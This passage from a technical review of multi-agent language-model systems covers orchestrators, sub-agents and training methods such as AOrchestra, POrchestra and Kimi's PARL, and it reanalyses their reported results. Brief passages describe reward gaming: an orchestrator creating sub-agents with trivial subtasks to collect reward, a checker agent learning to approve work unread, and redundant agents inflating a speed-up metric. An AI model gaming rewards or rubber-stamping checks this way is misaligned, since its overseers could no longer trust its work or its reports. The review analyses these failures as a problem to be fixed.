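Here $w_{t-1,i,j}$ is the rating that agent $j$ gave to agent $i$'s answer, and $I_{t,j}$ is agent $j$'s own contribution at the next step. Suppose two agents each have a contribution of 0.5 at the last step, and they rate a colleague's earlier answer 0.8 and 0.6. The colleague's contribution is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. An agent's score is the sum of its contributions over all steps. This method assigns credit without needing the correct answer, but it depends on the agents' ratings being sensible.

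On HumanEval, using these scores to keep 8 of 12 agents raised accuracy from 76.2% to 82.9%, a gain of 11 problems, and cut the calls per problem from 23.0 to 16.9. The 16.9 figure excludes the calls made during the trial run.

*Agents that Matter* (2026) found a similar benefit from smaller teams, after ranking agents by leaving each one out in turn. Removing the top-ranked agent raised success in 83% of the settings, by 6.4 points on average, and usually saved tokens too. Removing more agents eventually lowered success in every setting. The agents were removed between runs, so the results show that many teams would do better without one of their original members, but not that a system can identify that member partway through a task.

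### Replacing members and reorganising the team

Song and colleagues made the most direct comparison between a fixed team and a changing one. Their system, Captain Agent, works through a task one subtask at a time. For each subtask it lists the roles required, picks suitable agents from a library and writes new ones where the library has none. The team then discusses the subtask, and a "reflector" model summarises the discussion and points out unresolved disputes. Captain Agent uses the summary to decide whether to keep the team, change it or finish.

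In the ablation, one version kept the team it had built in the first round, and the other could change its team in every round. The version that could change its team scored higher on mathematics, programming, data analysis and chemistry, but not on physics. The largest difference was about 30 points on data analysis, which amounts to seven or eight problems.

The evidence is still thin. Each subject had between 17 and 25 problems, and Song and colleagues drew the mathematics and programming problems from ones that GPT-4 had previously failed. The changing version could rewrite its instructions between rounds as well as change its members, so new instructions alone might have produced some of the gain. In the full tests, Captain Agent, which assembles a new team for each subtask, solved 152 of the 196 MATH problems and 159 of the 164 HumanEval problems. The fixed pair of agents that wrote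 and ran code solved 146 and 154, so Captain Agent had only a small lead over a very simple system.

Cao and colleagues tested team changes on a much longer job, which can take days. Agents had to write a fast GPU kernel (a program that runs on a graphics chip) for one of the calculations in the DeepSeek-V3 language model. The score is the kernel's speed relative to an expert-written version, so 1.0 means equally fast. A supervisor agent checks progress at fixed intervals and whenever a team finishes, then works out why progress has stalled and designs the next team. Unlike AgentVerse, the system keeps a shared set of files that every new team inherits, including code, notes on failed attempts and the supervisor's reasons for earlier changes.

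In one case, the fourth team's report recommended a particular way of using the chip's fast matrix hardware, but the next three teams ignored it. The supervisor concluded that knowledge was getting lost between teams, so it created a "Knowledge Integrator" to combine all the findings into one plan and required later teams to read the plan. The recommended approach then passed its first test, and the ninth team built it into the kernel.

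With a matched token budget, the changing team reached 0.74, compared with 0.51 for a single coding agent and 0.31 for a fixed team of a profiler, a hardware researcher, a planner and an implementer. Cao and colleagues attribute the fixed team's poor start to a bug that resembles the Einstein team's mistake. The hardware researcher knew how the chip requires data to be arranged in memory, and the implementer had written code that arranged it differently, but neither compared the two. A single agent with both facts in its context would probably have seen the mismatch.

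Cao and colleagues take the gap between 0.31 and 0.74 as the value of changing the team, but several things make that figure unreliable:

- The fixed team ran once, while the changing team's score is the better of two runs.
- The paper's introduction gives the fixed team 55% of expert speed, not 31%.
- The fixed team used Claude Opus 4.7 and the changing team Opus 4.6, although the paper describes them as using the same model. The newer model should, if anything, have helped the fixed team.
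- The supervisor changes roles, working arrangements and shared notes together, so the test can't separate new members from better notes.

The fixed team also did worse than a single agent, which makes it a weak baseline. A fixed team with the same shared notes and a rule that agents read each other's code would be a fairer comparison.

Replacing a member can also disrupt the team. *TeamTR* (2026) measured this effect during training, not within a single task. After three small models had trained together for 20 stages, the researchers replaced the smallest with a larger one. The team's score on a set of competition mathematics problems immediately fell by 18% and recovered only gradually. First adapting the new model to the team's conventions largely avoided the drop. *EvoTeam* limits disruption by changing its roster only after a task ends. During the task, its Chairman can only reassign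 subtasks among the current members.

Changing the team helps most when the work itself changes, as it did when the kernel writers moved from getting correct results to finding bottlenecks. When tasks are alike, a fixed team may do nearly as well. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) tested SAIGE, a system that builds its network of agents as it works. On a research benchmark with fairly uniform tasks, a fixed network scored close to the full system across different numbers of agents. Raising the limit on agents, or letting sub-agents create further sub-agents, tended to lower scores and use more tokens.

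## Creating sub-agents one subtask at a time

AgentVerse and Captain Agent recruit a group of agents, which then discuss the work. An orchestrator can instead create one sub-agent at a time, reading each result before deciding what kind of sub-agent to create next. This suits a problem like the Einstein question, where the second lookup depends on the result of the first.

In SwarmBench, Gao and colleagues describe a shift from designing a fixed team to letting a model organise one as it works. They specify each sub-agent by its role, model, tools and local context. In *AOrchestra*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a system around nearly the same four items.

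### Four fields and two actions

In AOrchestra, every agent is a tuple:

$$\Phi = (I, C, T, M)$$

$I$ is the instruction, which states the objective and the success criteria. $C$ is the context, the findings from earlier work that the agent needs. $T$ is the set of tools it may use, and $M$ is the model that runs it. AutoAgents' Planner also filled in four parts for each expert, but before any work had started, so it had no findings to pass on.

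The orchestrator has only two actions, Delegate($\Phi$) and Finish($y$), where $y$ is the final answer. It can't search the web, run code or edit a file. A run goes as follows:

1. The orchestrator reads the task, a history of earlier delegations, the prices of the available models and the number of attempts left.
2. It either finishes or writes the fields of a new sub-agent.
3. The program starts that sub-agent, which works in its own loop for up to 50 steps. It sees its instruction and context, and usually the original question for reference, but not the orchestrator's history.
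4. The sub-agent reports its result and whether it is done. Another model then reads its log and summarises what it achieved and what remains.
5. The summary joins the history, and the orchestrator decides again, up to ten times in all.

Only short reports enter the orchestrator's context, so it doesn't fill up with search results. The aim is to choose an orchestration policy $\pi$ that maximizes success minus a penalty for cost:

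$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{\text{Success}(G)\} - \lambda \cdot \text{Cost}(\tau)\right]$$

Here $G$ is the user's goal, $\tau$ is the log of the run, and $\lambda$ sets how much success a dollar is worth.

### One question, two delegations

Ruan and colleagues print the orchestrator's decisions for a question from GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The task is to find how many of the "twelve animals of the Chinese zodiac" shown in a 2015 exhibition at the Metropolitan Museum of Art have a visible hand. The exhibition was named after that year's zodiac animal. These are the first two delegations, shortened:

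| Field | First delegation | Second delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Identify the exhibition and its twelve figures, look at their pictures (for example, catalogue numbers 1975.1.784 to 795) and count the visible hands | Find the set shown in "Celebrating the Year of the Ram" and its catalogue numbers, perhaps 02.18.730a to l, and count the figures with a visible hand |
| Context | 2015 was the Year of the Ram, and the museum owns a famous set of twelve figures | The exhibition's dates; the earlier catalogue numbers belong to unrelated drawings; many such figures hide their hands in their sleeves |
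| Tools | Not specified | Not specified |
| Model | Gemini-3-Flash | Gemini-3-Flash |

The orchestrator had supplied the first catalogue numbers from the model's memory, and the first sub-agent discovered that they were wrong. In the second delegation, the orchestrator warned the next sub-agent not to use them. The new guess was right. The fifth sub-agent ran out of steps, but it had noted that the snake's hands are hidden in its sleeves, and the orchestrator included that in the sixth sub-agent's context. By the seventh delegation, the orchestrator suspected that the answer was 11. It used three delegations to check, then gave 11, the correct answer. The run cost $3.06, about four times the average for a GAIA question.

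In this record, the orchestrator never set the optional tools field and had only one model to choose from. In Ruan and colleagues' main experiments, every sub-agent in a given run used the same model. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on tasks in a Linux command line, the orchestrator's prompt has no tools field, and sub-agents can only run commands and report back. The orchestrator therefore tailored sub-agents in the main results mostly through the instruction and the context.

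The orchestrator also didn't divide the question much. It asked nearly every sub-agent for the final count, so each one made a fresh attempt at the same problem with better notes. Terminal-Bench partly forces this pattern, because each sub-agent starts in a new copy of the environment and has to repeat the steps that worked before. On GAIA, 34 of the 132 successful runs took more than five attempts. A single agent that restarted every 50 steps with a summary of its own progress might get much of the same benefit, but Ruan and colleagues didn't test one.

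### What to pass to a sub-agent

Some systems use sub-agents only to keep contexts separate. Ruan and colleagues put two earlier methods, THREAD and Context-Folding, in this group. In Context-Folding, a model branches off to do a subtask, then compresses the branch into a short summary before it continues. The branch needs no special skills because its purpose is to avoid "context rot", the decline in a model's performance as its input grows.

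A new agent with its own context needs enough information to avoid repeating old mistakes, but giving it everything brings back the clutter that separate contexts were meant to remove. In AOrchestra, the orchestrator selects and condenses what seems relevant. Ruan and colleagues compared this approach with passing no context and with passing the full context on 50 GAIA questions.

The reported overall scores don't match the scores by difficulty level. The scores by level imply 19 easy, 27 medium and 4 hard questions, which gives the following counts.

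| Context passed | Easy (of 19) | Medium (of 27) | Hard (of 4) | Total correct | Recomputed score | Printed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 22 | 3 | 42 | 84% | 86% |
| Everything | 18 | 21 | 3 | 42 | 84% | 84% |
| Selected by the orchestrator | 19 | 24 | 3 | 46 | 92% | 96% |

Selected context still scores highest, but its lead over no context shrinks from 10 points to 8, or four questions. If it gained four correct answers and lost none, chance alone would produce a result that lopsided one time in eight. Its 46 correct answers also look lucky. Based on AOrchestra's success rate at each level of the full set, it would be expected to get about 41 of these 50 questions right, close to the 42 that the other two versions got.

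The test was also weak because the researchers changed only the context field. The orchestrator could still write earlier findings into the instruction, as it did with the catalogue numbers, so a sub-agent given "no context" could know about previous attempts.

Selection has its own risk, because the sub-agent sees only the orchestrator's version of events and can't check it against the log. In the zodiac run, the orchestrator wrote in its third delegation that the exhibition closed in August 2015 and in its fourth that it closed in January 2016. This error was harmless, but a similar one caused the Einstein team to fail.

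### Fixed specialists and current products

Ruan and colleagues contrast their approach with fixed specialists, whose instructions and tools a person writes in advance. Fixed specialists can't cover every subtask, and they need maintenance. The paper's example is Claude Code, but products now combine several approaches.

A custom sub-agent in Claude Code is a text file with a name, a description and a system prompt (the agent's standing instructions), and it can also list tools and a model. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude compares the task with the descriptions, picks a sub-agent and writes its assignment. The sub-agent works in its own context window and returns only a summary. Claude can also choose the model for each call. The file therefore sets the role and the limits on tools, while the instruction, the context and sometimes the model are decided at run time. Claude Code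 also has a general-purpose sub-agent for work that no specialist covers.

Anthropic uses sub-agents mainly for the reason behind Context-Folding, which is to keep a side task from filling the main conversation with search results and logs that won't be needed again. A fork is a separate option that reuses the main conversation's prompt and has exactly the same tools. Sub-agents can create further sub-agents, up to a depth limit. A specialist can also have a folder of notes that persists between conversations, which combines agent creation and written experience in one file.

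Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar design. OpenAI's *Subagents* lists three built-in agents, which are a general one, a "worker" that makes changes and an "explorer" that mostly reads code. Users can add their own. By default, at most six agent threads can be open at once, and sub-agents can't create sub-agents, because deeper nesting can multiply the number of agents, the cost and the delay. If the user doesn't specify a model, Codex can choose one, for example a fast model for scanning files.

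Claude creates sub-agents on its own initiative. According to OpenAI's May 2026 documentation, Codex creates them only when the user explicitly asks.

Google's *Subagents* describes a generalist agent for Gemini's command-line tool, meant to keep the main conversation uncluttered, and a specialist that operates a web browser. Willison (2026) lists products from Mistral, Cursor and others that follow the same pattern. In most of these products, separating contexts matters at least as much as specialisation, and a person can still write the specialists by hand.

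### Results, and a second team's results

Ruan and colleagues tested AOrchestra on GAIA, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real bugs in open-source software). The baselines were a ReAct agent, two open-source agents (OpenHands and the deliberately simple Mini-SWE) and, except on GAIA, Claude Code. AOrchestra always used Gemini-3-Flash as its orchestrator, and only the sub-agents' model changed. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in one run.

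| Benchmark | Model | AOrchestra | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (165 tasks) | Gemini-3-Flash | 80.00 | 66.06 (OpenHands) |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.87 | 63.64 (OpenHands) |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.61 | 54.55 (OpenHands) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (70 tasks) | Gemini-3-Flash | 52.86 | 34.29 (Mini-SWE) |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.43 | 30.00 (Mini-SWE) |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.71 | 34.29 (Claude Code) |
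| SWE-Bench Verified (100 tasks) | Gemini-3-Flash | 82.00 | 64.00 (ReAct) |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76.00 | 84.00 (Mini-SWE) |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.00 | 68.00 (OpenHands) |

With Gemini-3-Flash, AOrchestra leads by 23, 13 and 18 tasks, all larger margins than chance would usually produce. With the other two models, it leads by seven and ten tasks on GAIA and by one or two in three other settings, but it trails Mini-SWE by eight on SWE-Bench. In the comparisons with those two models, AOrchestra also has a Gemini orchestrator that the baselines lack.

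*AOrchestra* (Ruan et al.) reports its main gain inconsistently. The abstract gives a relative improvement of 16.28%, the conclusion an average of 16.28 percentage points, and the discussion of results 22.13%. The abstract of the version at ICML, a machine-learning conference, also describes the gain as relative. In the table, the gain over the best baseline on each benchmark averages 16.84 points, which matches none of these figures. The 22.13 is the difference, in points, between AOrchestra's average over the three benchmarks and Mini-SWE's.

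Some of the baselines look badly set up. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on SWE-Bench, Claude Code scored 25, while a plain ReAct loop with the same model scored 63. Claude Code was the only baseline with predefined sub-agents, so the comparison between fixed specialists and sub-agents made on demand depends on this doubtful score.

AOrchestra is also expensive. On GAIA it cost $0.79 a question, against $0.07 for a ReAct agent with the same model and the same limit of 500 steps. It scored 80.00% to ReAct's 49.09%, so each additional correct answer cost about $2.33. That may be a good price, because simply running ReAct three times wouldn't have caught up. Ruan and colleagues also report a score over three tries, which normally counts a task as solved if any try succeeds, and ReAct reached only 66.06% on GAIA that way. On SWE-Bench, Mini-SWE reached 85% over three tries and AOrchestra 86%, which suggests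 that orchestration there mostly made success more consistent.

A second team, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), found a much smaller advantage for AOrchestra when they ran it as a baseline for their own system in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*. They also used GAIA2, a set of 128 simulated scenarios in which agents handle email, calendars and other apps while new messages keep arriving. These are their results with Gemini-3-Flash, in percent.

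| Benchmark | AOrchestra | ReAct | Mini-SWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 76.4 | 69.1 | 75.2 |
| GAIA2 | 39.8 | 46.9 | 29.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 76.0 | 53.0 | 75.0 |

In Feng and colleagues' tests, AOrchestra's GAIA score was close to the original, but ReAct gained 20 points and Mini-SWE 17, which cut AOrchestra's lead over Mini-SWE to two questions out of 165. Across the three sub-agent models they tried, AOrchestra beat the better of these two single agents in four of nine comparisons. Feng and colleagues had an interest in their own system coming first, but not in how AOrchestra ranked against Mini-SWE, so their results are a good reason to think that weak baselines produced much of the original lead.

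Changing the type of sub-agent made less difference. On Terminal-Bench with Gemini-3-Flash, Ruan and colleagues' orchestrator solved 34 of 70 tasks with ReAct-style sub-agents and 31 with Mini-SWE-style ones. The order was reversed when each agent worked alone, with ReAct solving 20 and Mini-SWE 24. The three-task difference between the sub-agents could be due to chance. AOrchestra solved 37 of 70 tasks in the main table, so a different set-up or a rerun can change the score by about as much.

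### Sub-agents that ask for changes

An AOrchestra sub-agent keeps its four fields until it stops. If it lacks a tool it needs, the orchestrator finds out only when it reports back. Feng and colleagues put a number on the delay. Suppose a sub-agent runs for $H$ steps and a problem arises at a random moment. The average wait before the orchestrator can react is $H/2$ steps, and the chance that it reacts within $\delta$ steps is

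$$\Pr(\text{delay} \le \delta) = \frac{\delta}{H}$$

With a 50-step sub-agent, the average wait is 25 steps, and the chance of a reaction within 5 steps is 10%. Shorter sub-agents would reduce the wait, but each new one would start without its predecessor's working history.

POrchestra lets a sub-agent pause and send the orchestrator a message with its status, its request and the evidence for that request. The orchestrator can then revise the sub-agent's task, context, tools or step budget, and the same sub-agent continues with its history intact.

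In one GAIA case, the task was to find the 2020 population of Greenland according to Wikipedia as of 1 January 2021. The sub-agent could search and read pages, but after 26 steps it had found only newer figures, so it asked for access to old versions of the page. The orchestrator gave it a tool for running code, an example of how to query Wikipedia's page history and a budget of 15 steps. The next step returned 56,081. The zodiac run lacked this kind of tailoring, in which the orchestrator learns from the sub-agent which tool it needs.

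With Gemini-3-Flash, POrchestra scored 53.9% on GAIA2, against 39.8% for AOrchestra and 46.9% for ReAct. It beat AOrchestra by only three tasks on GAIA and one on SWE-Bench, so revising a sub-agent mid-run seems to help mainly when the situation changes while it works. Removing the ability to revise the task lowered the GAIA2 score by 10.2 points. Removing the ability to revise context, tools or budget lowered it by 7.8, 7.1 and 6.3 points respectively, but the order of those three could easily change in a rerun because each gap between them is only one scenario.

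Even with the extra messages, POrchestra cost less per task than AOrchestra when both used DeepSeek-V3.2 sub-agents, by 11% on GAIA and 40% on GAIA2. It cost less because its sub-agents wasted fewer steps.

### Teaching the orchestrator

Every delegation leaves a record of the information the orchestrator had and what it wrote in each field, so logs of good orchestration can serve as training data. Ruan and colleagues used such logs to train an orchestrator's weights and, separately, to rewrite its prompt.

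For the weights, they collected about 2,000 runs with Gemini-3-Flash as orchestrator, on a separate set of generated tasks called TaskCraft. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, to reproduce Gemini's decisions:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_t \log p_\theta(a_t^\star \mid s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is what the orchestrator knew at step $t$, and $a_t^\star$ is the action Gemini took. The small model only imitates these actions and, unlike LTC's agent, doesn't learn from its own failures. Ruan and colleagues left reinforcement learning of orchestration to others.

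| Orchestrator, with Gemini-3-Flash sub-agents | GAIA accuracy (%) | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 56.97 | $0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 68.48 | $0.68 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 80.00 | $0.79 |

The trained model solved 19 more questions at nearly double the cost. It also made 56% more attempts, so it may have partly learned just to keep trying. Making the untrained model use more of its ten attempts would have tested this. The small orchestrator costs $0.68, only 14% less than Gemini, because the sub-agents still run on Gemini and there are now more of them. Feng and colleagues trained a 9-billion-weight orchestrator for AOrchestra in the same way, and its scores also rose, from 63.0% to 70.1% on GAIA and from 29.7% to 39.1% on GAIA2, so the benefit of imitation looks real.

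The other experiment did not change the weights. Instead, it let the orchestrator, Gemini-3-Flash, fill in the model field for each sub-agent from a pool of models with different prices. After every batch of six runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the logs, scores and costs and rewrote the orchestrator's strategy. A comparison then determined whether to keep the new version. Five rounds raised GAIA accuracy from 72.12% to 75.15% and cut the cost from $0.70 to $0.57 per question.

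Accuracy rose by five questions out of 165, which could easily be due to chance. Ruan and colleagues don't mention a separate set of questions for the revision rounds, so up to 30 of the test questions may have shaped the prompt. Cost fell proportionally more, by about 19%.

Choosing a model for each subtask helped less than these figures suggest, though. AOrchestra scored 80.00% at $0.79 a question when every sub-agent ran on Gemini-3-Flash, and 67.87% at $0.14 when they all ran on DeepSeek-V3.2. Sending a random third of the questions to the DeepSeek version and the rest to the Gemini version would be expected to score about 76% at $0.57 a question. That is as good as the revised prompt, and it doesn't require judging which model suits which subtask.

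## Training orchestrators and whole teams on their joint logs

AOrchestra's small orchestrator learned by copying a stronger model's decisions, so its training didn't require judging which decisions were good. When a team instead learns from its own results, its log may contain the work of ten agents but only a single final score, so training needs a way to determine how much each agent contributed to that score.

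### One reward for three agents

Suppose the Einstein team has three members. A researcher finds the university, a historian finds the year it opened, and a checker replies "Looks right" to everything without reading it. The team tries the question four times, and every agent receives the team's reward.

| Attempt | What happened | Reward for each agent | Reward minus the average of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
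| 1 | Researcher and historian both correct | 1 | +0.25 |
| 2 | Researcher and historian both correct | 1 | +0.25 |
| 3 | Researcher and historian both correct | 1 | +0.25 |
| 4 | Researcher reports the diploma | 0 | −0.75 |

Under the simplest form of reinforcement learning, "Looks right" gets three boosts and no penalty, so the checker learns to idle.

Subtracting the average reward, as GRPO does, removes most of this bias. The checker's four updates add up to zero, as they should for an agent that made no difference. But training usually uses only a few attempts at each question, so in a lucky or unlucky batch the checker is still rewarded or penalised for what the other two agents did. The update for attempt 4 also penalises the historian, which made no mistake.

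A more exact method is to rerun the team without each agent. Without the checker, the team would still win three times in four, so the checker's contribution is 0. Without the researcher, the team might never win, which would make the researcher's contribution 0.75. This requires extra runs for every agent in every log, and few training methods do it. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, tagged 84 works by the unit that receives a reward signal. Only two assigned rewards to single messages, and only one of those estimated what would have happened without the message.

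### Training a team with fixed roles

SiriuS, a 2025 method, trains a team without estimating each agent's contribution. It runs agents in fixed roles, such as a physicist, a mathematician and a summariser, and saves the logs that end in a correct answer. Each agent then fine-tunes on its own part of those logs. When an attempt fails, an agent gets feedback based on the correct answer and tries again, and SiriuS adds the repaired solution to the saved logs as if it were the agent's first attempt. Reported gains on reasoning and biomedical questions range from 2.86% to 21.88%.

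Keeping whole successful logs gives every agent in them equal credit. In the example above, "Looks right" would enter the library three times. Repair is more precise because it changes what a particular agent wrote, but it needs the correct answer.

Multi-agent fine-tuning, also from 2025, gives each agent its own training data. Several copies of one model answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again, and the majority answer serves as the answer key. Some copies train on their own answers that matched the majority. Others act as critics and train on exchanges in which a wrong answer became a right one. The copies gradually diverge, and the group keeps improving for more rounds than a single model that trains on its own output. An obvious weakness is that copies of one model can share an error, which then becomes the answer key they train on.

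MAPoRL (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train several models together. Each model answers alone, and then they discuss the question for several turns. A verifier scores the answers, and models earn extra reward for correcting their own mistakes and for persuading others to correct theirs. In the experiments, models trained together collaborated effectively, unlike models trained alone, and the benefit extended to kinds of tasks outside the training data.

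In all three methods, a person chooses the team's agents. The same is true of Puppeteer, from *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (2025), but it learns which agent should act next. An orchestrator reads the state of the task, activates one agent from a fixed pool, reads the result and chooses the next agent. Reinforcement learning trains the orchestrator with a reward for answer quality minus a penalty for computation.

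If that charge were 0.05 per activation, a correct run that used the researcher and the historian would earn 0.90, and adding the checker would lower that to 0.85. The checker's weights don't change, but the orchestrator learns to stop calling it. The trained Puppeteer gave better answers with less computation, and it settled on compact patterns that returned to the same few agents. It can't create agents that aren't already in the pool.

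### Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained one of its Kimi models to create its own sub-agents. The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) introduces the method as Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL). Zhang calls it the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. OpenAI and Anthropic describe how Codex and Claude Code run sub-agents, but they don't say whether they train the coordination.

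PARL avoids credit assignment between agents by training only the orchestrator. Moonshot froze the sub-agents' weights, and the orchestrator reads their reports as text it didn't write, like search results. Every reward is therefore credited to the orchestrator's own decisions. Moonshot argues against training all the agents together because a correct final answer doesn't mean that every sub-agent did well, and because training becomes unstable when all the agents change at once. Training started with small sub-agents, which take less compute to run, and moved to larger ones later.

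The reward has three parts:

$$r_{\text{PARL}} = r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}}$$

$r_{\text{perf}}$ scores the final result. $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents. Without it, training tends to end in what the report calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator goes back to doing everything itself. This happens because an untrained orchestrator divides work badly, so delegation lowers its score at first, and it stops delegating before learning to do so well.

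Rewarding the orchestrator for creating sub-agents can cause a different problem, spurious parallelism, in which it creates many agents with nothing useful to do. $r_{\text{finish}}$ therefore rewards completed subtasks. But an orchestrator could still earn this reward by handing out trivial subtasks, so Moonshot reduced $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero over the course of training.

The table uses invented numbers to show why the reduction matters. Both constants start at 0.2, and each extra reward is either 0 or 1.

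| What the orchestrator does | Share of tasks solved | Average reward early in training | Average reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Creates agents with trivial subtasks, which all finish | 60% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Creates agents with useful subtasks, which all finish | 75% | 1.15 | 0.75 |

Early on, any delegation beats working alone, so the orchestrator keeps trying it. By the end, only delegation that solves more tasks still pays.

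Moonshot also chose training tasks that are hard to finish one step at a time, such as searching many independent sources, reading long documents and downloading large numbers of files. The prompts never tell the model to work in parallel, but the model has a limited number of steps, and splitting the work is the practical way to stay within the limit.

### Counting steps along the critical path

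The limit applies to critical steps. The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must run one after another. When several sub-agents work in parallel, only the slowest one adds to it:

$$C_{\text{crit}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\right)$$

Here $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$, and $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$ is the number sub-agent $i$ takes in that stage.

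Suppose an orchestrator takes 3 steps to plan, three sub-agents then take 12, 5 and 4 steps in parallel, and the orchestrator takes 2 more steps to merge their reports. The total work is 3 + 12 + 5 + 4 + 2 = 26 steps, and the critical path is 3 + 12 + 2 = 17 steps, so the speed-up is 26 / 17 ≈ 1.53.

Now the orchestrator adds a fourth sub-agent, which repeats work that another has already done and takes 4 steps.

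| Arrangement | Total steps | Critical path | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agents take 12, 5 and 4 steps | 26 | 17 | 1.53 |
| A redundant sub-agent adds 4 steps | 30 | 17 | 1.76 |
| The original work splits evenly into 7, 7 and 7 | 26 | 12 | 2.17 |

The redundant agent raises the speed-up from 1.53 to 1.76, although the run is no faster and takes 15% more steps. Dividing the original work evenly shortens the run. Speed-up is therefore a poor target for training. A limit on critical steps is better because it neither rewards nor penalises the redundant agent, which leaves the critical path at 17. Moonshot's reinforcement learning also includes a reward for token efficiency, but it is unclear from the main text of the report whether sub-agents' tokens count.

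Gao and colleagues found a similar gap in SwarmBench between running many agents and saving time. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once on average. But compared with running the same work serially, it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer at once.

### What Moonshot's numbers measure

K2.5 scored higher with its swarm than as a single agent on all three of the benchmarks that Moonshot chose for the comparison.

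| Benchmark | Single K2.5 agent | K2.5 with sub-agents | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard web questions) | 60.6 | 78.4 | 17.8 |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 72.7 | 79.0 | 6.3 |
| Moonshot's own swarm benchmark | 41.6 | 58.3 | 16.7 |

On WideSearch the swarm also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent.

The swarm's gain on BrowseComp falls from 17.8 points to 3.5 against a better baseline, a single K2.5 agent that scored 74.9 when the program discarded old material from its context. Much of the apparent benefit of sub-agents thus came from keeping the context short, which one agent can also do. Moonshot designed the tasks in its own benchmark to reward parallel work, so the large gain there is expected.

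These scores also can't show whether PARL worked, because they compare a swarm with a single agent rather than a trained orchestrator with an untrained one. The direct evidence is a training curve on which accuracy and parallelism both rise. The rise in accuracy is more informative, because the reward directly encourages parallelism, at least early in training.

Reproducing PARL would take a good deal of guesswork, because the report's main text gives no values for $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, no schedule for reducing them and no formula for either extra reward. *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce*, a newsletter article, lists the model's training data and training methods as undisclosed. That is overstated for the methods in general but about right for their details.

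Moonshot kept the same approach in K2.6. Its *K2.6 Agent Swarm* compares the approach to freezing the players and training only the coach. According to Zhang, the limits grew from 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps in K2.5 to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps in K2.6.

The July 2026 release of Kimi K3 changed the model more visibly than the swarm. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports 2.8 trillion weights, up from about 1 trillion, and a context window of 1 million tokens, compared with the 256,000 that K2.5 used in its tests. K3 scored 90.4 on BrowseComp with that window and no context management, 12 points above K2.5's swarm. The announcement gives no separate score for a K3 swarm and doesn't discuss how Moonshot trained one. The product's help page, Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, still names PARL and gives the limits of 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps.

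K3's post-training is different, though. According to notes on its technical report in an open-source inventory, *Kimi K3*, Moonshot trained nine separate experts, divided by subject and level of effort, and then distilled them into a single model. It isn't clear from the notes whether one of the experts specialises in orchestration.

### Learning from a sub-agent's complaints

PARL avoids having to work out which agent earned the reward, but the orchestrator may make dozens of decisions before the reward arrives. Feng and colleagues get a more specific signal from the requests that POrchestra's sub-agents send while they work. A request for a missing tool is evidence that the orchestrator delegated poorly several steps earlier.

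Their training method, On-Policy Orchestration Distillation (OPOD), uses these requests as follows:

1. The orchestrator's model reads its earlier decision, the sub-agent's log since then and the request.
2. It judges whether the decision caused the problem. An ambiguous assignment is the orchestrator's fault, but a user who changes the task halfway through is not, and OPOD ignores such cases.
3. If the decision was at fault, the model writes a hint. In the Greenland case, where the sub-agent couldn't reach old versions of a Wikipedia page, the hint might be that questions about a past date need a tool for running code.
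4. The same model looks at the original situation again with the hint in its context. Training moves the model without the hint towards the choices it makes with the hint.

OpenClaw-RL does something similar with hints from users' corrections. OPOD adds a term for the final result:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPOD}} = -R_\tau \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \lambda\, \ell_{\text{OPD}}$$

$R_\tau$ is the reward for the whole run, and $\ell_{\text{OPD}}$ measures the distance between the model's choices with and without hints. The reward term raises the probability of every decision in a successful run, including bad ones, so only the hints can identify a particular mistake.

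Feng and colleagues trained a 9-billion-weight orchestrator, first on expert runs and then with OPOD. These are its success rates, in percent.

| Training | GAIA | GAIA2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 29.7 |
| Imitation of expert runs | 72.4 | 43.8 |
| Imitation, then OPOD | 77.9 | 49.2 |
| Imitation, then OPOD without the reward term | 75.8 | 46.1 |
| Imitation, then OPOD without the hints | 76.1 | 46.1 |

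Imitation supplied most of the improvement on GAIA2. OPOD then added 5.5 points on GAIA, about nine questions, and 5.4 on GAIA2, about seven scenarios. The reward term or the hint term alone gave roughly half of that gain or more. Adding hints to the reward term gained only about three GAIA questions and four GAIA2 scenarios, so the case for hints is promising but unproven. As one would expect, hints helped more on GAIA2 tasks that involve changing requirements (7.8 points) and timing (7.9 points), although each group has only 32 scenarios.

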